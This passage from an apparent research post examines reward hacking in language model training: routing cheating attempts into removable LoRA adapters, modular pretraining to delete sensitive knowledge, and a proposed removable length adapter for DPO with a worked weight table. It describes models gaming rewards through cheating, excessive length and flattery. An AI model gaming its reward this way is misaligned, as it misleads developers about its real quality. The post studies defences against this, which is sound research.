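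The author first used such steering vectors to decide which attempts to route, and hacking disappeared. But a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well. The cheating examples had come from another model, so almost any meaningful vector could distinguish them from the trained model's own attempts. When the trained model produced all the attempts itself, no vector reliably identified cheating. The author concluded that steering vectors are too imprecise for this purpose in realistic settings.

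Using the vector only to set the starting values of two LoRA adapters worked better. One adapter started in the direction of cheating and the other in the opposite direction, and both were then trained on every attempt. The model hacked in 52.9% of cases with both adapters and 19.5% with the first deleted, a reduction of about 63%. Reversing the two starting directions still left a hacking rate of about 22%, so the cheating direction may have contributed little to the reduction.

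### Removable knowledge in larger models

Other researchers have used removable modules to control a model's knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, routing biology into a module and then deleting the module removed more biology knowledge than leaving the biology articles out of training did.

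In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues reported similar results in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject, and the gap between retained and removed abilities grew with model size. When they discarded half the labels, routing removed more knowledge than filtering or LoRA did.

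These experiments show that routing can isolate knowledge in models of several billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because text about virology is fairly easy to separate from other text, while an exploit such as excessive length can occur in the same response as a good answer.

### What a DPO version would need

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have tested a removable module against reward hacking in DPO. The closest work, *Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement*, finds that the difficulty of understanding a prompt mainly affects DPO's updates to lower layers, while uncertainty about the preference mainly affects updates to upper layers. This could help developers decide where to place a module, but it does not show that removing the module would remove an exploit.

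Adding a removable module would be technically simple. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) already trains LoRA adapters with DPO and uses the same model with its adapters switched off as the reference model, so a second, removable adapter would fit. Labelling is harder, because a monitor can flag a single attempt as cheating, but a DPO pair contains two responses and the exploit may be only part of the reason one of them was preferred.

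One way to label a preference pair is to shorten the longer response without changing its content and ask raters to compare the two responses again. If the longer response won before but loses once shortened, it probably won because of its length. Training could then update only the removable adapter on that pair.

However, labels that depend on which response won can introduce a new bias. In the earlier model, with weights a for quality and b for length, the longer but worse response won in 14 of the 100 pairs. If developers flag those 14 pairs, the shorter response wins every remaining pair in which quality and length conflict, so brevity now appears to help a response win.

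The table shows what the weights that remain after training would learn from the data under different approaches.

| Approach | a (quality) | b (length) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Leave out the 14 flagged pairs | rises without limit | falls without limit |
| Freeze a length adapter with b = 0.85, then delete it | 1.39 | 0 |
| Freeze a length adapter with b = 2, then delete it | 1.39 | −1.15 |

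Routing the 14 pairs to a removable module has a similar effect to leaving them out. Even after the full model has settled at the values it would reach under ordinary DPO, the other 86 pairs continue to push the retained weights towards quality and away from length. The module's weights cancel this push while the module is in place. Deleting it would leave a model that favours answers that are too short.

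Anchor pairs could prevent this. If both responses have the same length, length can't explain which one won, so developers can safely train the kept adapter alone on such pairs. They would need enough pairs to cover the prompts on which they want the model to improve, and would also have to match the responses for other artefacts, such as formatting.

An inoculation adapter could handle pairs in which the better response is also longer. Developers could train it on pairs of equally good responses that differ only in length, with the longer one always marked as chosen. *Selective Tie Learning* creates similar pairs by changing only irrelevant content, such as the number of emojis, but labels them as ties to train the model to ignore that content.

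With the length adapter frozen and active, the kept adapter would learn less from pairs where the longer response won and more from pairs where the shorter one won, as with Park and colleagues' length penalty. This method would not require anyone to decide whether a response won because of its length or its quality.

The last two rows of the table show that the adapter's strength would matter. If its bias matches the raters' bias, the kept weights learn only quality. If it is too strong, they learn a bias towards short answers, and if it is too weak, they still learn one towards long answers. Developers could tune the strength by measuring the length and quality of answers after deleting the adapter. They should also compare the result with the length penalty, which is simpler and may work as well for an artefact that a program can count exactly. A learned adapter would be more useful for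 artefacts such as flattery, which have no simple formula.

In offline DPO, learning a flagged exploit also couldn't stop unflagged ones from appearing in the data, because the responses are fixed. This effect seems to have helped GRAFT most in the arithmetic task. Online DPO might benefit from it, because the model writes new responses during training.

A removable module would not address every kind of reward hacking in DPO. When a bad response wins its only comparison by chance, developers cannot tell from the pair that the result is a mistake. Likelihood displacement moves probability to responses that may not appear in the data, so developers may have no example to label. The kept adapter can also cause displacement as easily as the removable one.
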